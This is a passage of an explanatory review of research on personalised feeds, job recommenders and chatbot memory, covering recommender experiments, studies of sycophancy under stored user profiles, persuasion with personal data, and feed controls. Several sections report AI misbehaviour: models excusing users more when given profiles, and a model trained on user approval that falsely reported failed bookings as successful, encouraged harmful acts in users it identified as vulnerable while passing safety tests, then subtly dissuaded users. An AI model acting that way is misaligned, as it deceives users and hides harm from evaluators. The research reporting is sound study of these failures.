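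The twenty interviews don't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had shown one. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap, but the criterion was easy to meet. People met it if they engaged with a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them a single coin, so one click in the mock feed could be enough to put a person with no strong preferences in the gap group.

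One participant reported liking a single post about a conspiracy theory and then getting a flood of similar posts, even though liking a post isn't a request for more.

### What shoppers gain

The evidence from online shops is much more favourable to systems that learn from behaviour. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports a large randomised experiment at an online retailer that had previously ranked products by how well they sold. When the retailer personalised the ranking, shoppers searched more and bought more.

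The researchers then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to a buyer and its price. They also inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. The retailer gave some weight to profitable products, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have good reason to serve shoppers well, because they want them to come back.

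An estimate like this takes people's choices as evidence of what products are worth to them. If someone buys a lamp on impulse and soon regrets it, the purchase still counts as a gain. Product returns are a useful check because they reflect what the buyer thinks after living with the lamp. In *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) report a two-year experiment with nine million shoppers at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer where Zuber works. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought than those who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy from the same category again. Feeds have no equally good signal of regret, because viewers can't return a video they've watched.

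Not everyone gains equally from personalisation. New shoppers gain nothing at first, because Wayfair shows them bestsellers until it has some history for them. Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated what happens when a browser such as Safari clears that history after a week without a visit. The average benefit to a shopper fell from $25 to $18. Shoppers who care most about price and those who find searching a burden lost the most. They either left sooner or bought something that suited them less. A rule meant to protect shoppers may therefore do the most harm to those with the least money to spare, although the simulation doesn't count the value of privacy itself.

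Personalised ranking could also cost consumers money, even if it is right about their tastes, because sellers may change their prices in response. Kaye, who studied hotel bookings, estimates that personalised ranking raises consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if hotels keep their prices fixed. Once hotels adjust their prices, consumers end up worse off than without personalisation, by about 5% of revenue. A likely reason is that a hotel has less need to be cheap when the website shows it mainly to people who already like that sort of hotel.

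*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that engagement on Netflix would fall by 12% if the company ranked titles by popularity instead of personalising its recommendations. Most of the extra viewing comes from matching titles to the right people rather than from simply displaying them. This is good evidence that past viewing contains information about people's tastes, but the study measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether people were glad they watched.

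### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

A job recommender has to predict both whether someone would like a job and whether she could get it. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with France's public employment service, starting with two ways of ranking vacancies. One scored how well a vacancy fitted the criteria job seekers had given when they registered, such as occupation, pay and travelling distance. The other used a model trained on past hires, which mostly predicted whether an application would succeed.

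The two rankings hardly overlapped. On average, the vacancy that best fitted a person's stated criteria ranked 4,403rd by hiring prospects. A typical recommendation based on stated criteria had a 2% chance of success, compared with 6% for one based on past hires.

In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each received ten vacancies from one of five lists: the two original rankings and three mixtures of them. They gave each of the first two vacancies a score out of ten. The list built from stated criteria alone got the lowest ratings and the fewest clicks. The list that did best on both measures kept the half of the vacancies with the better hiring prospects and ranked those by stated criteria. It raised the share of vacancies people clicked on from 4.2% to about 4.8%.

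People disliked the list that followed their own criteria most closely, which is slight evidence against relying on stated preferences. But the employment service had decided how much each criterion counted. Occupation and skills made up two thirds of the score and pay less than 7%, and a job seeker who cared mostly about pay could not change these weights. The list therefore tested the service's fixed weights at least as much as it tested people's knowledge of what they wanted.

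Bied and colleagues also worked out how a recommender should combine the two predictions. In their model, a person applies when the job seems worth the effort and the risk of rejection. The value of showing her a vacancy is then proportional to:

chance of being hired if she applies × −ln(1 − chance that she applies)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The second part grows faster than the chance of applying, because the jobs people are very likely to apply for tend to be the ones they would gain most from. The numbers below are an invented example for a newly qualified nurse.

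| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance of being hired if she applies | Value (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research nurse | 30% | 2% | 7.1 |
| Hospital ward | 20% | 5% | 11.2 |
| Care home | 10% | 6% | 6.3 |

The ward job is the best one to show her, but a system that ranked jobs by how likely she was to apply would put the research job first, and one that ranked them only by her prospects would put the care home first.

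The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and tested newer models. One predicted applications, and another combined predictions of applications and hires with the stated criteria. Both got about twice as many applications as the stated-criteria list. The researchers estimated that the combined model's ranking was close to the best possible in value, and that the model predicting only applications did a little worse. Although ranking by behaviour alone is a mistake in theory, it lost little of the estimated value in this experiment.

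That may be because applying for a job takes effort. In the two-selves model, the reflective self is more likely to be behind an application than behind a pause over a video. However, the researchers assumed that people apply only when it is worthwhile, so their estimate couldn't have detected badly judged applications. Hires couldn't settle the question either, because the first experiment led to only three and the second to too few for firm conclusions.

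### Telling people to go to bed

Behaviour can show only how people respond to things they have seen. If a feed's algorithm wrongly predicts that someone dislikes cookery, it will show her hardly any, so her behaviour will provide little evidence to correct the error.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video apps disturbed this pattern by accident. In spring 2022, the company recorded 28 celebrities gently telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, it gave these clips a higher score for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once one of the clips had appeared in a user's feed.

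During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrities. The system learned from how those users reacted to the clips. Afterwards it showed them a larger share of games, anime and sport, which celebrity fans also tended to watch, and a smaller share of books and news. Live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking didn't control, were no more popular than before.

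The researchers can't completely rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app. The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. Only about 18% of the boosted group got a reminder in their feed, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from that difference, one clip of under thirty seconds nearly doubled the late-night use of the people who saw it because of the boost.

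Whether those people got what they wanted depends on whom we ask. The company could point out that they watched a larger share of the videos it offered them, which usually means the recommendations have improved. Anyone who judged the campaign by its stated aim would call it a failure. A viewer who listened to an actor tell her to go to bed might have been interested in the actor or in the advice, and the system could act on the advice only by showing her fewer videos. The researchers didn't measure how users slept or whether they were happy with the change.

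### When people's answers mislead

Researchers can instead ask users what they want, but the answers are also flawed, partly because people like to look good. A student who divides ten coins in front of a researcher may give several to a fact-checking site and none to gossip, and still enjoy the gossip. Kim and colleagues had participants choose for an imaginary person partly to reduce this bias, but those choices measure what participants think is good for somebody else, which may not be what they want for themselves.

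The feeds that Kim's participants built were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, whereas Milli's participants, who rated tweets from their own feeds, filtered out political opponents. This may be because people favour variety more readily when someone else has to read it. The difference could also come from the posts, since Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a balanced set.

Memory can also distort survey answers. If a survey asks the nursing student how she liked her feed last month, one vicious argument about hospital staffing may affect her answer more than forty pleasant posts she has forgotten. Milli and colleagues avoided this by asking people about each tweet as soon as they had read it. This made the questionnaire long and repetitive, and they couldn't rule out that people got tired and answered carelessly. Answers also go out of date. The French job seekers had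 given their criteria when they registered, and someone who has been out of work for six months may have become less particular about the commute.

Ratings of single posts also don't show what mix of posts a user wants, even if a platform can predict every rating perfectly. Suppose that the student sincerely says yes to twelve posts, nine of them about hospital staffing. A system that picks ten of the twelve has to include at least seven on staffing, though she might have wanted only two.

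In an interview, people can describe what they want from their feed as a whole. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants who did this preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. Participants who instead specified what they wanted through a structured manual process were almost evenly divided, as 33% preferred the new feed, 28% preferred the baseline and 37% had no preference.

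How a system asks people what they want therefore seems to matter a great deal, which fits the poor results of the French list built from registration forms. Even after an interview, nearly three in ten people preferred the baseline, so a company that built feeds from interviews would need to let users switch back.

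## What a personal profile does to a chatbot's answers

A chatbot that stores months of conversations may have more information about its user than an interviewer could gather in an hour. It can use this information to improve its advice, or merely to make the advice more appealing to the user.

Suppose the nursing student has skipped her turn to clean the kitchen three weeks in a row and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. Her profile mentions night shifts and an exam. These answers are invented.

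| What the chatbot uses | Its answer |
|---|---|
| No profile | Yes, three weeks is a long time. It suggests an apology and a rota. |
| Profile, used well | Yes, three weeks is a long time. It suggests an apology and moving her turn to Thursday, when she has no shift. |
| Profile, used badly | No, she was exhausted, and a good flatmate would have understood. |

The Thursday suggestion makes the advice easier to follow without changing the verdict. The last answer uses the same facts to excuse her. Most of the research has tried to measure how often a profile leads to this second kind of answer.

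### Thirty-eight students and their chats

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges put their usual questions to a chatbot that the researchers had set up with GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student sent 90 messages on average, on subjects from cooking to statistics.

The researchers then took ten quarrels from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten, readers had decided that the poster was. They rewrote the quarrels so that any student might have asked about them, and put them to five models. The models saw either the question alone, the question with a participant's chats, or the question with a short memory profile distilled from those chats. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done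 something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a student's chats (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
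| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are in percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in three out of ten cases without a memory profile and in about three out of four with one.

A profile contains less information than the chats it came from, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the researchers presented the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. Knowing the user seems to have mattered less, because models were no more sycophantic towards students whose personality they had described accurately. Even conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A test with the same instruction and an empty profile would have helped to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of knowing the user.

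### Mirrored politics

Jain and colleagues also measured whether the chatbots reflected the students' political views. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, with and without access to a student's chats, to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. The student then rated how similar each explanation was to their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

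The chats made no significant difference on average, but they did when a model could tell what the student thought. A student who asks only about statistics homework gives the model little to mirror. The researchers had each model guess the students' politics, and the students scored the guesses for accuracy. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the guess was very accurate than when the model declined to guess.

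About half the time, students gave different ratings to the explanations written with and without their chats. This is weak evidence of tailoring, because a chatbot that must name one policy may well name a different one when asked again, even with the same input.

A chatbot does no harm by mentioning one policy that suits the user, but if every policy it mentions suits her, she may come to think there are few serious alternatives.

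### When agreement is a fault

In all ten quarrels the user was in the wrong, at least according to Reddit. But in ordinary conversation the user is often right, and a chatbot that agrees with her is then correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separates warranted from unwarranted agreement.

The chatbot should tell the nursing student that she did well if she writes that she rechecked a dose and caught a mistake, but not if she writes that she skips the second check whenever she feels sure. The researchers' grading program first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or a matter of values. It then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval. It flags any answer that doesn't challenge a claim that needed correcting, even if the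 answer doesn't praise the claim. The program matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each designed to get a chatbot to agree with that person. They gave the messages to 14 models and varied what came before each message.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement (percentage points) |
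|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

A matching profile increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The user's apparent openness to disagreement also mattered. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

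On average, the profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points, and the increase was the same whether the stakes were high or medium.

### Why the two studies differ

Jain and colleagues found much larger increases in sycophancy than Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its sycophancy rose by 45 points in the Jain study, while no model's rose by more than 21.4 points in the Bhattacharjee study.

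The questions are a better explanation. Jain and colleagues used ten moral disputes, which contain no facts to check, and limited answers to 75 words, which leaves little room for caveats. They also told the models to personalise their answers. Meta's messages included factual claims and claims about the user's own work, some of which a good model could recognise as false.

The studies also differ on the cause. Jain and colleagues found that understanding the user made no difference and that irrelevant conversations increased agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stranger's profile did almost nothing and that irrelevant conversations slightly reduced agreement. The results may differ because the students' profiles had nothing to do with the quarrels, whereas Meta's researchers wrote each message with one person in mind, so the model could also infer from that person's profile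 which answer she was hoping for.

Neither study tested a commercial chatbot's memory feature. Companies don't give researchers access to these features in the same way as the models themselves, so Jain and colleagues built their own profiles, while Meta's users were fictional. It is fairly clear that a profile makes many models more agreeable, but it is unclear how large the effect is for an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude.

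### Personal facts in the wrong place

A chatbot can also misuse a profile without flattering the user. In one test in *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages. The right answer has nothing to do with food, so using a recipe to explain encryption would probably make the answer worse.

Hu and colleagues wrote 1,700 such tests, based on long conversations by 20 people. They checked for irrelevant personal details, for sycophancy, and for answers that kept returning to the same few facts about the user. When they connected six models to four kinds of memory software, overall scores fell by 26% to 61% compared with the same models without memory.

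More elaborate memory software tended to do worse. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o Mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search of old conversations, and 38.0 with a system that summarises the user. The software nearly always retrieved something, even when nothing was relevant, and the models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention per word as the question.

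Memory also made the models worse at recognising when users referred to events that had never come up. GPT-4o Mini's score for resisting these false memories fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. If the nursing student wrongly recalled telling a chatbot that her supervisor had approved a shortcut, the chatbot might well confirm that she had told it so.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models and found large differences in how they handled irrelevant facts. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal details, a profile lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 100 to 12 but GPT-5.4 mini's only to 97.3. Searchable memories lowered scores only slightly. In this set-up, the software first checked whether a question needed any memories, which would have helped with the question about HTTPS.

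### Fewer suggestions

Wang and colleagues also examined which useful suggestions a model leaves out when it has a profile. Using 100 requests for advice and 50 invented people, they pooled all the models' suggestions, about twenty for each request. A language model then marked which would be useful to each person, and human checkers agreed with about 84% of its choices. GPT-5.4 gave 87% of a person's useful suggestions without a profile, but only 34% with one.

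The person's sex, age and health partly determined which suggestions disappeared. For example, a chatbot might leave a climbing club off a 60-year-old woman's list of ways to get fit. She would have loved the club, but she wouldn't know it was missing.

A low score isn't always bad. An answer that discusses three options in depth covers fewer than a generic list of ten, but many people would prefer it. Wang and colleagues found that larger changes in a chatbot's behaviour didn't always make its answers less useful. Their measure of sycophancy can also mislead, because it counts movement towards the user's views as a fault even when her preference is harmless. Still, they showed that the profile causes this movement. When they reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched sides.

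### Do human ratings reward flattery?

A profile can make a chatbot flatter someone only if the chatbot already tends to flatter. The usual explanation for this tendency is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and that training on those ratings teaches the model to agree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three public collections of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic made with paid workers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries. In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

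Part of the gap came from cases where the user was right and deserved agreement, so the theory that people broadly reward flattery has weak support. The evidence is stronger for cases in Chatbot Arena where a user made a wrong moral claim. The gap there was 23.4 points, but in Community Alignment it was slightly negative for the same kind of claim. A company that wants a less flattering chatbot could start by choosing different raters.

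Companies also train chatbots on ratings from other language models, and badly written instructions for those ratings can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and trained copies of a small model with criteria that stressed each value or its opposite. Stressing the value increased unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, by about 3 points on average. With randomly chosen values the effect went either way, so the risk comes from particular instructions rather than from asking a chatbot to be kind.

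### Training on users' approval

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to please one rater in particular. It can learn to please particular users if a company trains it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down, because it can learn about them from their conversations and profiles. In theory, a system rewarded for approval can get more reward by influencing the person who gives it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a real model and simulated users.

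They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so after a few rounds of training the chatbot told them that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

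The researchers then made the therapy task more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, for instance that they were easily persuaded. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and abusive language were no worse than before training.

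Williams and colleagues programmed some of the users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It is still a good reason to distrust averages, because a company could read thousands of this chatbot's conversations and find nearly all of them harmless.

A milder failure reached the public in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some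 cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so generally.

Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company went with the users' response and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

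The withdrawal is compatible with Meta's finding that human raters favour agreement only slightly. This slight preference may do little damage while other parts of the training counteract it, but considerable damage once a company weakens those parts.

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. Some got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, and others got one that was more willing to disagree.

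People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often. Its users still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

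These are effects on what people intended to do, and we don't know how many of them later apologised. The researchers also compared one chatbot with another, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off using neither.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

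The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of AI advice, and 82% expected it to drive people apart.

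Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from the chatbot's information and allow for its flattery. This works better for advice about an investment than about a quarrel with a flatmate. Even slanted investment advice can teach the user something because the chatbot has information about investing that she doesn't, whereas its only information about her flatmate is what she has told it.

The experiments also got different results on whether people like sycophancy, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the usual amount of flattery with less, and their participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more, and their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Both results make sense if commercial chatbots already flatter people about as much as they like. Companies would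 then have no reason to increase the flattery and no commercial reason to reduce it.

Results on some tasks are less reassuring. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a popular chatbot's help. Its default replies made them more confident but no closer to finding it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of their mistaken beliefs. Beginners may be especially vulnerable because they can't easily tell when praise is undeserved.

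Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann gave the chatbot a stored profile of the user. Profiles make many chatbots more agreeable, and agreeable chatbots can make people surer that they are right, but there is little direct evidence on whether giving a chatbot a profile makes its user surer in this way.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

A profile might also help a chatbot change someone's mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these details.

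With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that people moved towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is equivalent to odds of 1.81 to 1. Because the two differed in more than their access to personal data, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the data to find out what it added.

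Salvi and colleagues first reported that personal data made a significant difference, but they corrected a calculation error in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in odds from personal data at 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain. The experiment was too small to tell whether the data helped a lot or not at all.

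Other research is mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), ChatGPT wrote adverts, political appeals and health messages to match people's psychological traits, and these influenced attitudes and intentions. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* mentions research in which tailoring a fixed political message to someone's demographic group added little, but suggests that tailoring could matter more in a conversation.

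Basic facts such as age and political affiliation would probably give a persuader a small advantage. Six months of private conversations might help much more, because they would reveal what someone worries about and which arguments have persuaded them before. These experiments didn't test the effect of having such conversations to draw on.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to answer without the profile. The nursing student would then be more likely to hear that she was wrong about the kitchen, but she would also lose the suggestion about Thursday. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the useful part.

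Wang and colleagues had models consider whether a question needed the profile and memories before answering it. The table gives the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where higher is better.

| What the score measures | No profile or memory | Profile and memory | Profile and memory, with the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal facts | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Including useful suggestions | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
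| Resisting sycophancy | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

The extra step removed most of the irrelevant facts but much less of the narrowing and sycophancy. It is easy to tell that cooking is irrelevant to a question about web pages, but harder to tell that the user's night shifts are relevant to when she cleans the kitchen and not to whether she should have cleaned it.

Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The stronger methods improved scores on the study's tests by up to 20%, but some made the model up to 8.5% worse at answering questions that did depend on its memories. The gentler methods avoided this loss but improved test scores by at most 6.7%. No method brought scores close to those of a model without memory.

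Changing the training is not reliably better. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training on users' approval. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned a subtler tactic. Instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded, it talked users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

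Some commercial models do much better than these experiments suggest. A profile hardly affected Claude 4.6 Opus in Meta's tests, and it had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 in the students' quarrels. The studies don't show what the companies did differently. A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. On Wang and colleagues' stricter measure of sycophancy, OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 scored 76 without a profile but only 10 with one.

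Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots could show users which remembered details shaped an answer, or check for sycophancy by comparing the answer with one written without any context. They didn't test either idea, but the student could do a rough version of the comparison herself by turning memory off and asking again.

Companies could also warn people that chatbots flatter. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from what a chatbot tells them. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of something false much less often than users who didn't, but some still did. The users who knew quickly grew suspicious of a chatbot that flattered them constantly, which suggests occasional flattery is harder to guard against.

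## Can people steer their own recommendations?

Someone who suspects a chatbot of flattery can turn off its memory and ask again. A feed is harder to check, but platforms have begun to let users describe what they want to see. These controls help only if people use them and can express what they want, and if the ranking follows their instructions.

### What the platforms offer

The oldest controls are buttons on individual posts. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced "Show more" and "Show less", which the company has since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested".

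Newer controls cover whole topics. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" gives users an editable list of topics based on their activity in the app. Social Media Today reports that Instagram first tested the feature in October 2025 on Reels, its short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, got its own version in June. Its users can also make "Dear Algo" requests, such as asking for more posts during a live basketball game, which expire after three days (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*). Facebook followed in October with controls for its feed and Reels (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Users can add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm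 controls*).

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets users choose whole feeds, including ones that other people have built. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. People can build their own with outside tools such as SkyFeed and Graze, though these mostly require writing rules about keywords and sources.

Instagram gives users less control over whose posts they see than over which topics they see. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in June that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts users never chose to follow. He added that as software gets better at prediction, "our sense of agency gets smaller" (reposted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*). But Instagram's Your Algorithm works by topic, so a user can't use it to ask for more posts from the accounts she follows.

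Instagram users have some control over how much they see from people they follow. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a separate "Following" view, which shows the newest posts first, and a list of favourite accounts that get priority in the main feed. Users can also snooze recommendations. None of these controls lets them choose what share of the main feed comes from people they follow, such as two thirds. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that Instagram head Adam Mosseri has shown prototypes that make topic controls easier to reach, while users are still asking for a chronological feed of people they follow.

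### Who sets the goal?

Meta still decides what the ranking is for. Its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists some of the predictions behind the ranking. They include how long a user will watch Reels after opening one, whether she will click to comment, visit the author's profile or turn on the sound, and whether she would click "Interested" if asked. A user can tell Instagram that she likes cookery but can't stop it from ranking cookery videos by how long she is likely to watch.

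Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, show how a company can combine a user's request with its own goal. Their system, built at Meta, keeps a written profile of what the user has said she likes and dislikes. A language model scores how well each post matches the profile, with negative scores for things she dislikes. The system removes posts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest by:

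final score = α × match with her request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The company sets α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the nursing student asks for more cooking and fewer arguments about work. The numbers below are invented.

| Post | Match | Predicted engagement | Score if α = 0.2 | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil recipe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Photo of a dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
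| News about hospital staffing | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Furious argument about staffing | −0.9 | 0.9 | Removed | Removed |

The furious argument disappears whether α is 0.2 or 0.5, but the recipe she asked for comes last at 0.2 and first at 0.5. In both cases, a company could truthfully say that it had taken her request into account. Xu and colleagues don't name the app they tested, so this may not be the formula behind Your Algorithm.

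On Bluesky, whoever builds a feed sets its goal. A user who dislikes that goal can switch feeds without leaving the network, which gives her more control over her recommendations than a list of topics does.

### Do the buttons work?

Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's feedback buttons. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube different feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. The researchers counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Telling YouTube not to recommend the channel prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

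A later audit found "Not interested" much more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage.

The two results are compatible because the automated accounts had watched little else and kept pressing the button, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had ordinary viewing histories and pressed it when they felt like it. Persistent use of the button can probably shift a feed, but a few clicks do little against years of viewing. Many people never try it. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users for the same audit, 44% didn't know the button existed.

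A test by Xu and colleagues suggests why a button may do so little. They found that Meta's existing predictions, such as the chance that a user would click "Show less", hardly distinguished posts that fitted the user's stated wishes from posts that didn't. At the 90th percentile, the predicted chance of "Show less" was 0.208 for posts that fitted and 0.199 for posts that didn't.

The researchers then ran an experiment for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. Some users got new buttons with reasons they might dislike a post, such as its subtopic or style. A language model wrote these reasons for the particular post. Other users got both the buttons and the new ranking. The table shows changes relative to the existing feed.

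| Outcome | New buttons only | New buttons and new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | No significant change | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | No significant change | −2.74% |
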